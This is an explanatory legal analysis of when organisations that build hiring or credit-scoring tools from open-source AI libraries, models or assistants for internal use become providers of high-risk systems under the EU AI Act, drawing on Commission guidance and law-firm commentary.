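# Whether organisations that build on open-source AI for their own use become providers under the EU AI Act

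## The EU AI Act's two main roles and its high-risk uses

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives the "provider" of a high-risk system most of the duties, including proving that the system complies before anyone uses it. The "deployer", who uses the system, has fewer duties. Usually a vendor is the provider and its customer is the deployer. But many companies are left unsure who the provider is when, for example, a firm downloads a free model, builds a CV-ranking tool from it for its own recruiters and sells nothing. Such a firm has no vendor, or at least none who knew that the open-source parts would end up in a hiring tool.

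The Act needs a provider because its drafters modelled it on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, one manufacturer answers for the design, shows that the product meets the requirements, affixes the CE mark and takes the product back if it proves dangerous. The Act shares much of that law's vocabulary, and its current definitions, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), include CE marking, conformity assessment, recall and market surveillance. Such rules depend on identifying someone who can change the design, which a user often cannot do. They fit in-house systems less neatly than bought ones, because an in-house system doesn't pass from one party to another.

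### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

Under Article 3(3), a provider is any person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. Under Article 3(4), a deployer is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

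Placing a system on the market means being the first to make it available in the EU. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The firm with the CV ranker doesn't supply it to anyone, so this part of the definition is unlikely to apply to the firm. The alternative, "putting into service", also covers a builder's own first use.

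An organisation can hold more than one role at once and must then meet the duties of each, according to Recital 83, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles. For example, a bank that builds a scoring tool and also runs it could be both its provider and its deployer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change these definitions.

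Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as shown in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An in-house builder has no sales material, so most of the evidence will probably come from its specifications and the instructions it gives its staff.

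According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the system's examples promote it. A company that offers its staff a general assistant "for all HR work" may therefore have built a high-risk system unintentionally.

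The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are the most detailed official reading of the high-risk rules, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

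### Library, model and system

Annex III, the list that makes hiring and credit tools high-risk, covers AI systems, but much of what a firm downloads is only a library or a model. A library is reusable code, such as PyTorch, which developers use to train and run neural networks. A model is the result of training, such as one of the language models that the French company Mistral releases for download. A system is what people work with, for example a page where a recruiter uploads two hundred CVs and gets back an ordered list. Under Recital 97, a model is an essential component of a system, but it needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. The developers at the firm with the CV ranker therefore created the hiring system themselves when they added the prompt, the scoring routine and the screen to the model they had downloaded.

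Under Article 3(1), an AI system must infer from its input how to generate its output, so a filter that only applies a rule written by a recruiter, such as "must hold a driving licence", is probably not an AI system.

An organisation cannot avoid the rules by dividing a tool into modules. When several AI components together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as a single system for classification. It applies the same approach to AI agents that work through linked actions. For example, an organisation that combines a CV parser from one open-source project, a language model from another and its own ranking script has to classify the combination as one system.

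### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already need a safety assessment by an outside body, such as many medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the specific uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas and include hiring and credit tools. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Being listed does not make a use illegal. The provider classifies its own system before putting it into service, and market surveillance authorities can check the classification.

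Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates. The European Commission reads this broadly. In its view, recruitment begins when an employer searches a database for possible applicants, before any formal procedure, and selection includes choosing freelancers. A tool evaluates candidates if it scores them, ranks them or predicts their suitability. It must appreciably influence the decision about who gets the job but need not determine it.

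One of the Commission's worked examples is very close to the CV ranker. The tool compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores, a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters remain free to override it. The Commission still places it in the high-risk class, because the scores are a primary input to the shortlist and could push down women or people with disabilities. Other tools in the same workflow come out differently:

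| Tool | Classification in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks CVs against a job description | High-risk | Scores are a primary input to shortlisting |
| Searches professional sites and CV databases and returns a shortlist | High-risk | Filters and identifies candidates |
| Organises CV information in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt under Article 6(3) | Limited function, no material effect on selection |
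| Checks a bar membership number against the official register | Exempt under Article 6(3) | Confirms a fact and nothing more |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt under Article 6(3) | Purely logistical |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Outside point 4(a) | Does not recruit or select anyone |

The sourcing tool and the searchable database differ only slightly. Search software built on open-source language models commonly orders its results by how closely they match the query, so a recruiter who pastes a job description into such a database gets something very like a ranking. The Commission gives no example of this, but it generally treats scoring or ranking input as going beyond a procedural task, which suggests that the database would then be high-risk.

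### Creditworthiness and the fraud exception

Point 5(b) covers AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The European Commission defines evaluating creditworthiness as assessing a person's ability and willingness to pay, and a credit score as any representation of that assessment, whether a number, a ranking or a label. A tool that analyses only company accounts is not covered. Under the Commission's draft, assessing an owner who backs a company loan is not covered either, because the company is the main beneficiary.

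The Commission also limits point 5(b) to "essential private services". It counts ordinary loans, mortgages, bank accounts and card limits as essential, but not margin trading, premium credit cards or travel loans. A lender that relies on this limit must show the authority that its tool serves only non-essential products. The phrase appears in the heading of point 5 and in a recital, but not in point 5(b) itself, so a court could read the point more widely. A travel lender that builds its own scoring tool would therefore have only the Commission's draft to support its claim that the tool falls outside point 5(b).

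Whether a tool falls under point 5(b) also depends on its function. A tool that only sets interest rates is outside the point, even if it uses an existing credit score, but one that assesses the borrower and sets the rate in a single process is inside. Software that monitors existing loans for early signs of default, for the bank's internal prudential purposes, is also outside.

Point 5(b) contains its own exception for systems that detect financial fraud. In the Commission's reading, fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, as with a tool that spots forged payslips or altered identity documents. Such a tool still qualifies if its output later feeds into the credit assessment. A tool whose main purpose is to predict repayment does not qualify, even if it includes fraud checks. Anti-money-laundering software is not covered by the exception, but it usually falls outside point 5(b)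 anyway because it does not assess credit.

### The Article 6(3) exceptions and profiling

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
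- it performs a preparatory task for a later assessment.

The European Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. In its example, a job-description generator performs a narrow procedural task if it writes up qualifications chosen by a recruiter. The generator is high-risk if it devises the qualifications itself or goes on to judge CVs against the description it wrote.

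None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. The Commission lists performance at work, economic situation and reliability among these aspects. A CV ranker processes personal data automatically to estimate how well a person would do a job, and a credit scorer does the same to estimate whether a person will repay. Both are therefore high-risk, however small their part in the final decision, and it is hard to see how a builder could design either one to avoid profiling.

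A tool that profiles people cannot use the exception, even if those people are not job applicants. The Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. It might otherwise meet the third condition, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling. Merely sorting people by a fact such as age is not necessarily profiling, because the definition requires some assessment or prediction.

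A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before first use and register the system in an EU database. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. The authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

The European Commission says that having a recruiter make the final decision does not keep a tool out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's purpose, which human involvement does not change. Article 14 already requires human oversight for every high-risk system. Such oversight can help a provider show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but adding a review step is not enough.

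The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* instead treats material influence on employment decisions as the key issue. The draft guidelines give some support to both readings. Purpose decides whether a system is on the high-risk list, while influence matters mainly in deciding whether an exception applies, though the Commission also uses it to decide whether a tool evaluates candidates at all. For a tool that ranks CVs, both readings lead to the same result.

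### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, so a firm that is both provider and deployer of an Annex III system has sixteen more months to meet both sets of duties.

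Legislators justified the delay mainly by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Standards matter to a small in-house team because a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

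The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that go into service before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's draft still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private firms may not keep the exemption for long, because teams that build on open models tend to replace them often, and the legislators did not specify whether replacing a model with a newer one counts as a significant design change.

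## When building a system for internal use makes a firm its provider

A firm that builds a CV ranker for its own recruiters is most likely both the provider and the deployer of that tool, even if nobody outside the firm uses it. Under Article 3(3), the firm is the provider if it develops the tool and puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, directly to the deployer or for "own use" in the EU.

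### The CV ranker under each condition

On an ordinary reading the firm developed the ranker, because its own staff turned the downloaded model into a hiring system.

The firm puts the ranker into service when its recruiters first use it on real applicants. The firm built the ranker for this, so this is also use for the intended purpose. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers inside and outside the EU, so the developers' location does not matter. For example, a US company that gives recruiters in its Dublin office access to a ranker built in Chicago puts the ranker into service in the EU. If the company runs the ranker only in Chicago and sends Dublin a shortlist, Article 2(1)(c) may apply instead, because staff use the output in the EU.

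A ranking tool that displays the firm's logo when it opens meets the Act's condition that a provider put the system into service under its own name or trademark. It is less clear whether a tool with no name on it meets that condition.

The firm is also the deployer, because it uses the ranker under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe having authority as taking responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used. Employees who follow the firm's instructions are not separate deployers.

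*Provider or operator?*, by the German law firm HÄRTING Rechtsanwälte, gives the closest published example. An HR department asks the company's own IT staff for a tool that uses a large language model to pre-sort job applications. HÄRTING concludes that the company is the provider of a high-risk system, with the full set of provider duties. If the company had bought a finished recruitment tool, it would only be the deployer, which HÄRTING's English text calls the "operator".

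Austria's AI service desk, run by the regulator RTR, reaches the same conclusion. Its *FAQ* states that a company developing an Annex III system purely for internal use has the duties of both provider and deployer. The page still gives the old start date for the high-risk rules, but this does not affect its answer about roles.

In its transparency guidelines, adopted in July 2026, the European Commission similarly says that a company or public authority is a provider if it develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service for its own use under its own name. The guidelines mainly concern the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but the high-risk rules use the same definition of provider. None of these three documents binds a court.

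### Whether "supply" requires a second party

In everyday English, supplying something usually means giving it to someone else. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* describes a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system and "makes that system available to others". By that description, the firm with the CV ranker would only be a deployer, because its recruiters are part of the firm.

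The text of Article 3(11) does not support this. It lists supply to the deployer and supply for own use as alternatives, and the second would be redundant if supply always required another party. McCann FitzGerald's description is a one-sentence reminder in a briefing on transparency duties, and the briefing does not argue that internal tools are exempt.

*Putting into Service*, a guide by the compliance firm Compliance Kit, also leaves out own use. It defines putting into service as the deployer's first productive use and lists deployer duties as the main consequences. A firm that builds a system in-house and relies on this guide could overlook the provider duties.

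*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a much fuller analysis. Pistillo is mainly concerned with AI companies that use their most capable models internally, but the argument also applies to an HR tool. The Act does not define "supply", so Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that the word means "making available", and concludes that a developer can make a system available for its own use. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish internal from external users, and Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, has no general exclusion for internal systems.

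Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing a system on the market. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. Under these definitions, a company that gives its staff a work tool might be placing it on the market. But Pistillo doubts this reading because it would leave very little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The firm with the CV ranker is covered whether or not this reading is right.

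Pistillo still calls the treatment of internal deployment an open question, noting that California's SB 53 expressly mentions internal use and the EU Act does not. However, the specific objections in the memorandum concern general-purpose models, scientific research and testing before launch, not ordinary business tools in daily use. The Commission had already taken a position on those tools in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, the Commission interprets "putting into service" as covering both supply to third parties and in-house development and deployment.

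### Whether an unbranded tool has a provider

A firm could argue that it does not put an internal tool into service "under its own name or trademark" if the tool has no logo or product name. PYMNTS's *Prohibited practices under the AI Act* lends this some support, because it treats the phrase as a real limit on who is a provider but treats the bans in Article 5 as applying regardless of branding. RTR, however, says that any "naming" of an internal system is irrelevant, though it gives no reasons. The Commission's chatbot example does not settle the point, because that chatbot does go into service under the organisation's name.

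RTR's answer is hard to reconcile with the wording alone, but it fits the phrase's likely purpose. When one company orders a system from another, the name helps show which of them is responsible for it. The name isn't needed for that when the same firm builds and uses the system.

The literal reading would also allow a firm to avoid the heaviest duties by removing a logo, which would leave a high-risk system with no provider. The European Commission's service desk explains that providers of high-risk systems must put their contact information on those systems. It would be odd if a firm could avoid that duty by omitting the information. A court would therefore probably side with RTR, although the literal reading has the most support in the text of any reading contrary to RTR's.

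### Whether integrating a model counts as development

The argument that a firm that connects to someone else's model is only using AI probably fails for the firm with the CV ranker. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3 key definitions*, a compliance guide, considers firms that integrate a model through an API (an interface for sending requests to software that someone else runs) to be deployers in almost all cases. Its test is whether the firm controlled the system's development, including its training, its configuration and the definition of its purpose and capabilities. The firm with the CV ranker did not train the model, but it configured the system and decided what it was for, so it would probably be a provider under that test. The guide also accepts that a company that develops a system for internal use is a provider.

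HÄRTING Rechtsanwälte takes the opposite view on APIs. It says a company that builds an internal tool is generally the provider, even if the tool calls a purchased language model through an API. Yet it also says that writing system prompts, connecting a knowledge base and designing an interface generally count only as using a system, although much the same steps turn a model into a CV ranker.

The two statements are compatible if the answer depends on what the firm started with. A firm that writes instructions for a finished AI assistant is configuring a system that already has a provider, whereas a firm that starts with only a model must build the system itself. HÄRTING does not put the distinction this way, but it follows from Recital 97, which distinguishes models from systems. On this reading, the result is the same whether the firm downloads the model or uses it through an API.

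The European Commission's service desk similarly says that an employer is not a model's provider if it gives its staff licences for a model already on the market. But it says a company that integrates such a model into its own AI system may have duties under the rules for AI systems.

The distinction is less clear for AI agents, which staff can sometimes set up by writing instructions inside a vendor's product. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal commentary, lists creating an agent to sift CVs as one way to become a provider, but cites no article of the Act for this. If the vendor's product is already an AI system, the firm has arguably changed that system's purpose rather than developed a new one, and Article 25 would then determine who the provider is.

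### Provider of the system but not of the model

Under Article 3(3), a firm can become the provider of an AI system by putting it into service, but it becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI model only by placing the model on the market. The provider of a CV ranker is therefore not automatically the provider of the model inside it. If the firm downloaded the model, the model's developer has normally already placed it on the market.

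Fine-tuning the model (training it further on the firm's own data) is unlikely to change this. The European Commission regards a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the modification would have to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A firm that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand old job applications would use far less.

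Under Recital 97, the duties for models do not apply to a firm that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's service desk accordingly treats internal use that affects the rights of people in the EU as placing the model on the market. Ranking job applicants probably affects their rights, so a firm that uses its own model to do this would be the provider of both the model and the system.

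Pistillo reaches a similar conclusion from another sentence of Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once the model's provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that the Act would otherwise cover internal systems built on narrower, less capable models but not internal use of the most capable ones.

### Tools built to order

A firm can be a provider without writing any code, because Article 3(3) also covers those who have a system developed for them. HÄRTING Rechtsanwälte applies this to agencies and concludes that the client is the provider if it sets the requirements and controls the process. For example, a firm might hire a contractor to build a CV ranker, specify how the ranker should score applicants, and run it under the firm's own name. The contractor developed the system and supplied it for first use, but not under its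 own name, so only the firm meets every condition.

If the contractor instead sets up a ranking product that it already sells under its own name, the contractor is the provider and the firm is the deployer. Some projects will fall in between, such as one where a contractor reuses the same scoring engine for several clients but designs a different screen for each. The European Commission's service desk says that whoever trains a model may not be the party in charge of its development, and that deciding who is in charge requires a case-by-case assessment of the contracts and other factors. This guidance is about models, but Article 3(3) uses the same words for systems.

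HÄRTING considers the parties' actual functions decisive in determining who is the provider. Naming a provider in the contract does not settle the question, although the contract can shape those functions by giving one party control over the design.

If a firm pays a recruitment agency for a shortlist and the agency runs its own ranker on its own responsibility, the firm is probably neither the ranker's provider nor its deployer. The European Commission gives a similar example from advertising, where a client that does not decide whether or how its agency uses AI is not a deployer. But a firm that brings in freelance recruiters to operate the firm's own ranker under the firm's control remains the deployer.

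### Tools shared within a corporate group

Companies in the same group are usually separate legal persons, so a tool that one builds for another is not simply an in-house tool. RTR says only that the companies' roles then depend on the circumstances of each case.

Suppose a German subsidiary builds a CV ranker and its sister companies in France and Spain use it. The German company developed the system and supplied it to deployers for first use, so it is probably the provider, even if it does not charge them. The French and Spanish companies are deployers if they decide what to use the ranker for and how, whether or not they have technical control over it. The European Commission applies this test to corporate groups in its transparency guidelines.

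A parent company could be the provider if it wrote the specification and had the subsidiary build the ranker under the group's brand, just like a client that hires a contractor. It could also be a deployer if it decides how every subsidiary must use the ranker.

The European Commission is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain. They may help with commissioned and group systems, but their announced subject is Article 25, not the definition of a provider in Article 3(3).

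### Where the exemption for testing ends

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a system goes on the market or into service. The firm with the CV ranker can therefore compare models, adjust its prompts and test the ranker on vacancies it filled years ago. The exemption ends at the latest when recruiters first use the ranker to choose among real applicants.

The exemption gives an in-house team less freedom than it seems to, because the provider must complete the conformity assessment before first use. Data Protection Report warns that the technical documentation is harder to compile after development. A team that ignores the Act during development may later have to reconstruct why it chose a particular model or data set.

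A firm cannot extend the exemption in Article 2(8) by calling its first use of a system a pilot. The European Commission says the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a firm could not rely on it for a month-long trial in which three recruiters shortlist real applicants. Article 60 has separate rules for such tests.

The wording of Article 2(8) does not settle how to treat a trial in which the ranker scores live applications but recruiters see the scores only after making their decisions. The trial resembles development because it cannot affect any applicant's chances, but the applicants and the setting are real.

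Article 2(6) separately exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university could rely on this exemption to build a CV ranker and study its biases with invented CVs, but not to use the same tool to hire its own staff.

Pistillo interprets this exemption narrowly because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. The Act defines neither, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Official guidance on REACH treats laboratory work under controlled conditions as scientific research, and improving a production process in a pilot plant as product-oriented research. By analogy, a company team that refines its own hiring tool is doing product-oriented research, and the Act applies once the tool goes into service. Pistillo acknowledges that the boundary is still blurred. The European Office of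 Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both exemptions, particularly for product development.

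## How open-source licences and changes of purpose affect who is the provider

An open-source licence does not stop the firm with the CV ranker from being its provider. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems. The exemption also does not cover practices banned by Article 5 or systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change this wording.

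### Why the exemption does not cover the CV ranker

The firm puts the ranker into service as a high-risk system when its recruiters first use it on real applicants, so the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) cannot apply from then on. Margaret Hartnett, co-founder of Progressio AI, explains that the Act covers a prohibited system under any licence, but covers an open-source high-risk system only if someone places it on the EU market or puts it into service there. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited".

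The firm would probably fail an earlier condition too. The exemption is for systems released under an open licence, but the firm built a private system from downloaded open-source parts and released nothing. Publishing the ranker's code would not help, because the recruiters would still use the ranker to sort applicants.

The same code can probably be exempt for one organisation and covered for another, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose. For example, if a developer publishes a text classifier for sorting customer emails and a firm uses it to sort job applications, only the firm puts it into service as a high-risk system. The Act has no rule on this exact situation.

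### Who benefits from the open-source rules

Most of the open-source rules help people who publish components, not organisations that build systems from them. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four exemptions, in Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6).

Article 25(4) requires suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and help they will give. It exempts those who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, so the maintainers of PyTorch do not need an agreement with every firm that uses it. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. Recital 89 encourages developers of open components to document them anyway, for example with model cards.

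Article 53(2) exempts developers of open general-purpose models from documenting them for the authorities and for firms that build on them. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) and information about its architecture and use, and the model must not pose systemic risk. Article 54(6) also exempts developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there for such models. All these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The French consultancy inno3 therefore considers the exclusion of open-source AI from the Act "largely formal".

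Recital 102 describes an open licence as one that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the software or model. Under Recital 103, a developer loses the open-source exceptions by charging for a component or otherwise monetising it, for instance through paid technical support, unless the transaction is between microenterprises. Even if a library's developer loses the exceptions, the firm that used the library is still the provider of its own hiring system.

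### Whether a free upload places a system on the market

Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, uploading a system to a public repository for free can place it on the market, but only if the upload is part of a commercial activity.

Recital 103 states that offering components through open repositories is not, in itself, monetisation. This suggests that a volunteer who uploads a weekend project is not acting commercially, although the recital explains who can use the open-source exceptions and does not define commercial activity. A company that publishes a free CV screener to attract customers to its paid hosting service is probably placing the screener on the market. A university group that publishes one alongside a research article is probably not placing it on the market, but that could change if the group also sells support.

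For general-purpose models the answer is clearer, because Recital 97 names direct download as one way of placing a model on the market.

### How Article 25 makes someone else the provider

A deployer can also take over the role of provider from someone else. According to European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens in three circumstances:

- it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system;
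- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk" so that the system becomes high-risk.

In each case, the system must already be on the market or in service. The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, though it may have to help the new provider.

Article 25(1) does not apply to a firm that builds a new system from a bare model or library, since there is no earlier AI system to rebrand, modify or repurpose. If such a firm is a provider, it is one under Article 3(3), because it developed a system and put it into service for its own use. A compliance team that checks only Article 25 could wrongly conclude that the firm is just a deployer.

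#### Rebranding

A firm that puts its own logo on a bought CV-screening product becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else, although a contract can leave the provider's duties with the vendor. Open-source licences are unlikely to do this, because they commonly disclaim warranties and rarely address duties under the Act.

#### Substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, lists "substantial modification" among the concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises further questions.

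*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Daniel Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department reconfigures the system to assess existing staff for promotion, adds performance reviews and attendance records, and introduces a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's conformity assessment did not anticipate the changes, in which case the retailer would become the provider.

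Schnurr finds smaller changes harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings. Any of these could alter how the system treats different groups, even if nobody changes the code. If the vendor replaced the underlying model, Article 25 would not make the retailer the provider, because the vendor would have made the change.

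The Blue Guide on EU product rules offers one possible test for substantial modification. As Schnurr summarises it, a modification is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and requires new protective measures. On that approach, correcting a display error is maintenance, but adding video analysis to a CV ranker is more than maintenance because it creates new ways to treat applicants unfairly.

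A firm that built its own ranker is already the provider, so a substantial modification does not change its role, but it does require a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning after launch does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented in the first one. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of that first assessment. An in-house team that expects to replace its open model every few months could therefore describe the replacements there and set limits on changes in performance, although it is uncertain how much this would cover.

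Schnurr recommends keeping routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a large one. CERRE's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. They have an interest in a high threshold for substantial modification, although CERRE says they are not responsible for the paper's contents.

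#### Change of purpose

The change-of-purpose rule in Article 25(1)(c) matters most for general-purpose AI systems, such as chat assistants, which have many uses. In Schnurr's main example, a company licenses a chat assistant that is not on the market as a high-risk system. The company builds a recruiting tool that sends the assistant a prepared prompt with a job description and CVs through an API, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c) because it has changed the assistant's purpose, even though it has made no technical changes to the assistant.

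If the API gives access only to a model, the company is instead the provider under Article 3(3). This matters in practice because a company that becomes the provider under Article 25 may be able to ask the original provider for help.

Schnurr considers a second case unclear, in which a company gives all its employees a general assistant and HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves. Some HR staff use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and others to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. If these uses changed the assistant's purpose, many deployers would become providers of high-risk systems. Schnurr argues that this could conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

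The company's instructions could help distinguish these uses. If the company gives recruiters a template for comparing candidates and tells them to use it, it has arguably given the assistant a new purpose. If one recruiter pastes in a CV against company policy, the company has made no such decision, and the use may instead be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. This distinction is an inference, and it does not cover the common situation in which managers know that recruiters use the assistant to compare candidates but have never approved or banned it.

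AI agents make the problem harder. An agent connected to a company's email and files might compare job applicants while preparing for a hiring meeting, even though nobody deployed it for recruitment. Schnurr says Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to such systems because it assumes that someone has chosen the new purpose.

### How a vendor's exclusions affect its customers

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification could shift provider duties between the vendor of a general assistant and its customers. Under the draft, an assistant marketed without consistent exclusions counts as high-risk. Mayer Brown's briefing *EU AI Act News* (2026) therefore warns that a single potential purpose could make a system high-risk.

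Suppose a vendor advertises an assistant "for every team in your company" and its terms do not mention hiring. On the Commission's reading, the assistant is already high-risk and the vendor is its provider. A customer that uses it to compare job applicants does not make it high-risk, so Article 25(1)(c) should not apply. The customer may remain a deployer if it uses the assistant as supplied, but it could become the provider by putting its own name on the assistant or substantially modifying it.

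If a vendor clearly and consistently excludes hiring in its contracts, instructions and advertising, the possibility of using its assistant for hiring does not make the assistant high-risk. A customer that sets it up to rank CVs therefore changes its purpose and becomes the provider. The exclusion can also free the vendor from having to help that customer under Article 25(2). Customers therefore have good reason to read a vendor's usage policy before setting up an assistant for HR.

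These results are inferences from the draft, and they depend partly on who has to classify the system. Article 25(1)(c) applies to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". If a vendor fails to classify its assistant as high-risk when paragraph 12 would require it, a literal reading of Article 25(1)(c) could make the customer the provider because of the vendor's mistake. Asking how the vendor should have classified the assistant would be more consistent with the rest of the Act, but no court has decided which reading is correct.

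Paragraph 12 could also affect open-source assistants. A company that publishes one commercially and recommends it for every kind of work might be placing a high-risk system on the market, and would then lose the exemption in Article 2(12). The company could use the licence to exclude hiring, but Recital 102 describes free and open-source licences as allowing free use, so a licence that bans particular uses may no longer qualify. Putting the exclusion in the documentation might avoid this. Schnurr has asked for guidance on what form such restrictions should take and where they should appear.

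The Commission's promised guidelines on Article 25 should explain in more detail when each of the three circumstances applies. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to develop them in 2026. The European Office of Cyprus also lists separate guidelines on substantial modification. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* requires the Commission to cover both subjects but sets no deadline for either. In June 2026, Schnurr described both sets as still in development.

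### Four starting points compared

Who is likely to be the provider depends mainly on what the firm downloaded and what it then did with it. In each case below, the firm uses the result to rank real applicants.

| Starting point | What the firm does | Likely provider of the hiring system | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library, such as PyTorch | Trains a model and builds a ranker around it | The firm | Article 3(3); fairly clear |
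| An open-weight model, which anyone can download | Adds prompts, scoring and a user interface | The firm | Article 3(3); fairly clear |
| A general-purpose assistant | Sets it up to rank CVs | The firm if the vendor clearly excluded hiring; otherwise perhaps the vendor | Article 25(1)(c) and the Commission's draft; unsettled |
| A finished open-source CV screener | Installs it and runs it unchanged | The publisher if it acted commercially; otherwise possibly nobody | Inference from Article 3; unsettled |

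The first two cases lead to the same result because neither a library nor a model is an AI system. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeat this point for models. In both cases, the firm itself adds the other components needed for an AI system.

The finished screener is the hardest case because a provider must develop a system or have it developed, and the firm may have done neither. Installing a program and entering a job description is not development in the ordinary sense of the word, and the firm did not ask anyone to write the program. The firm does put the screener into service for its own use, but that meets only part of the definition of a provider.

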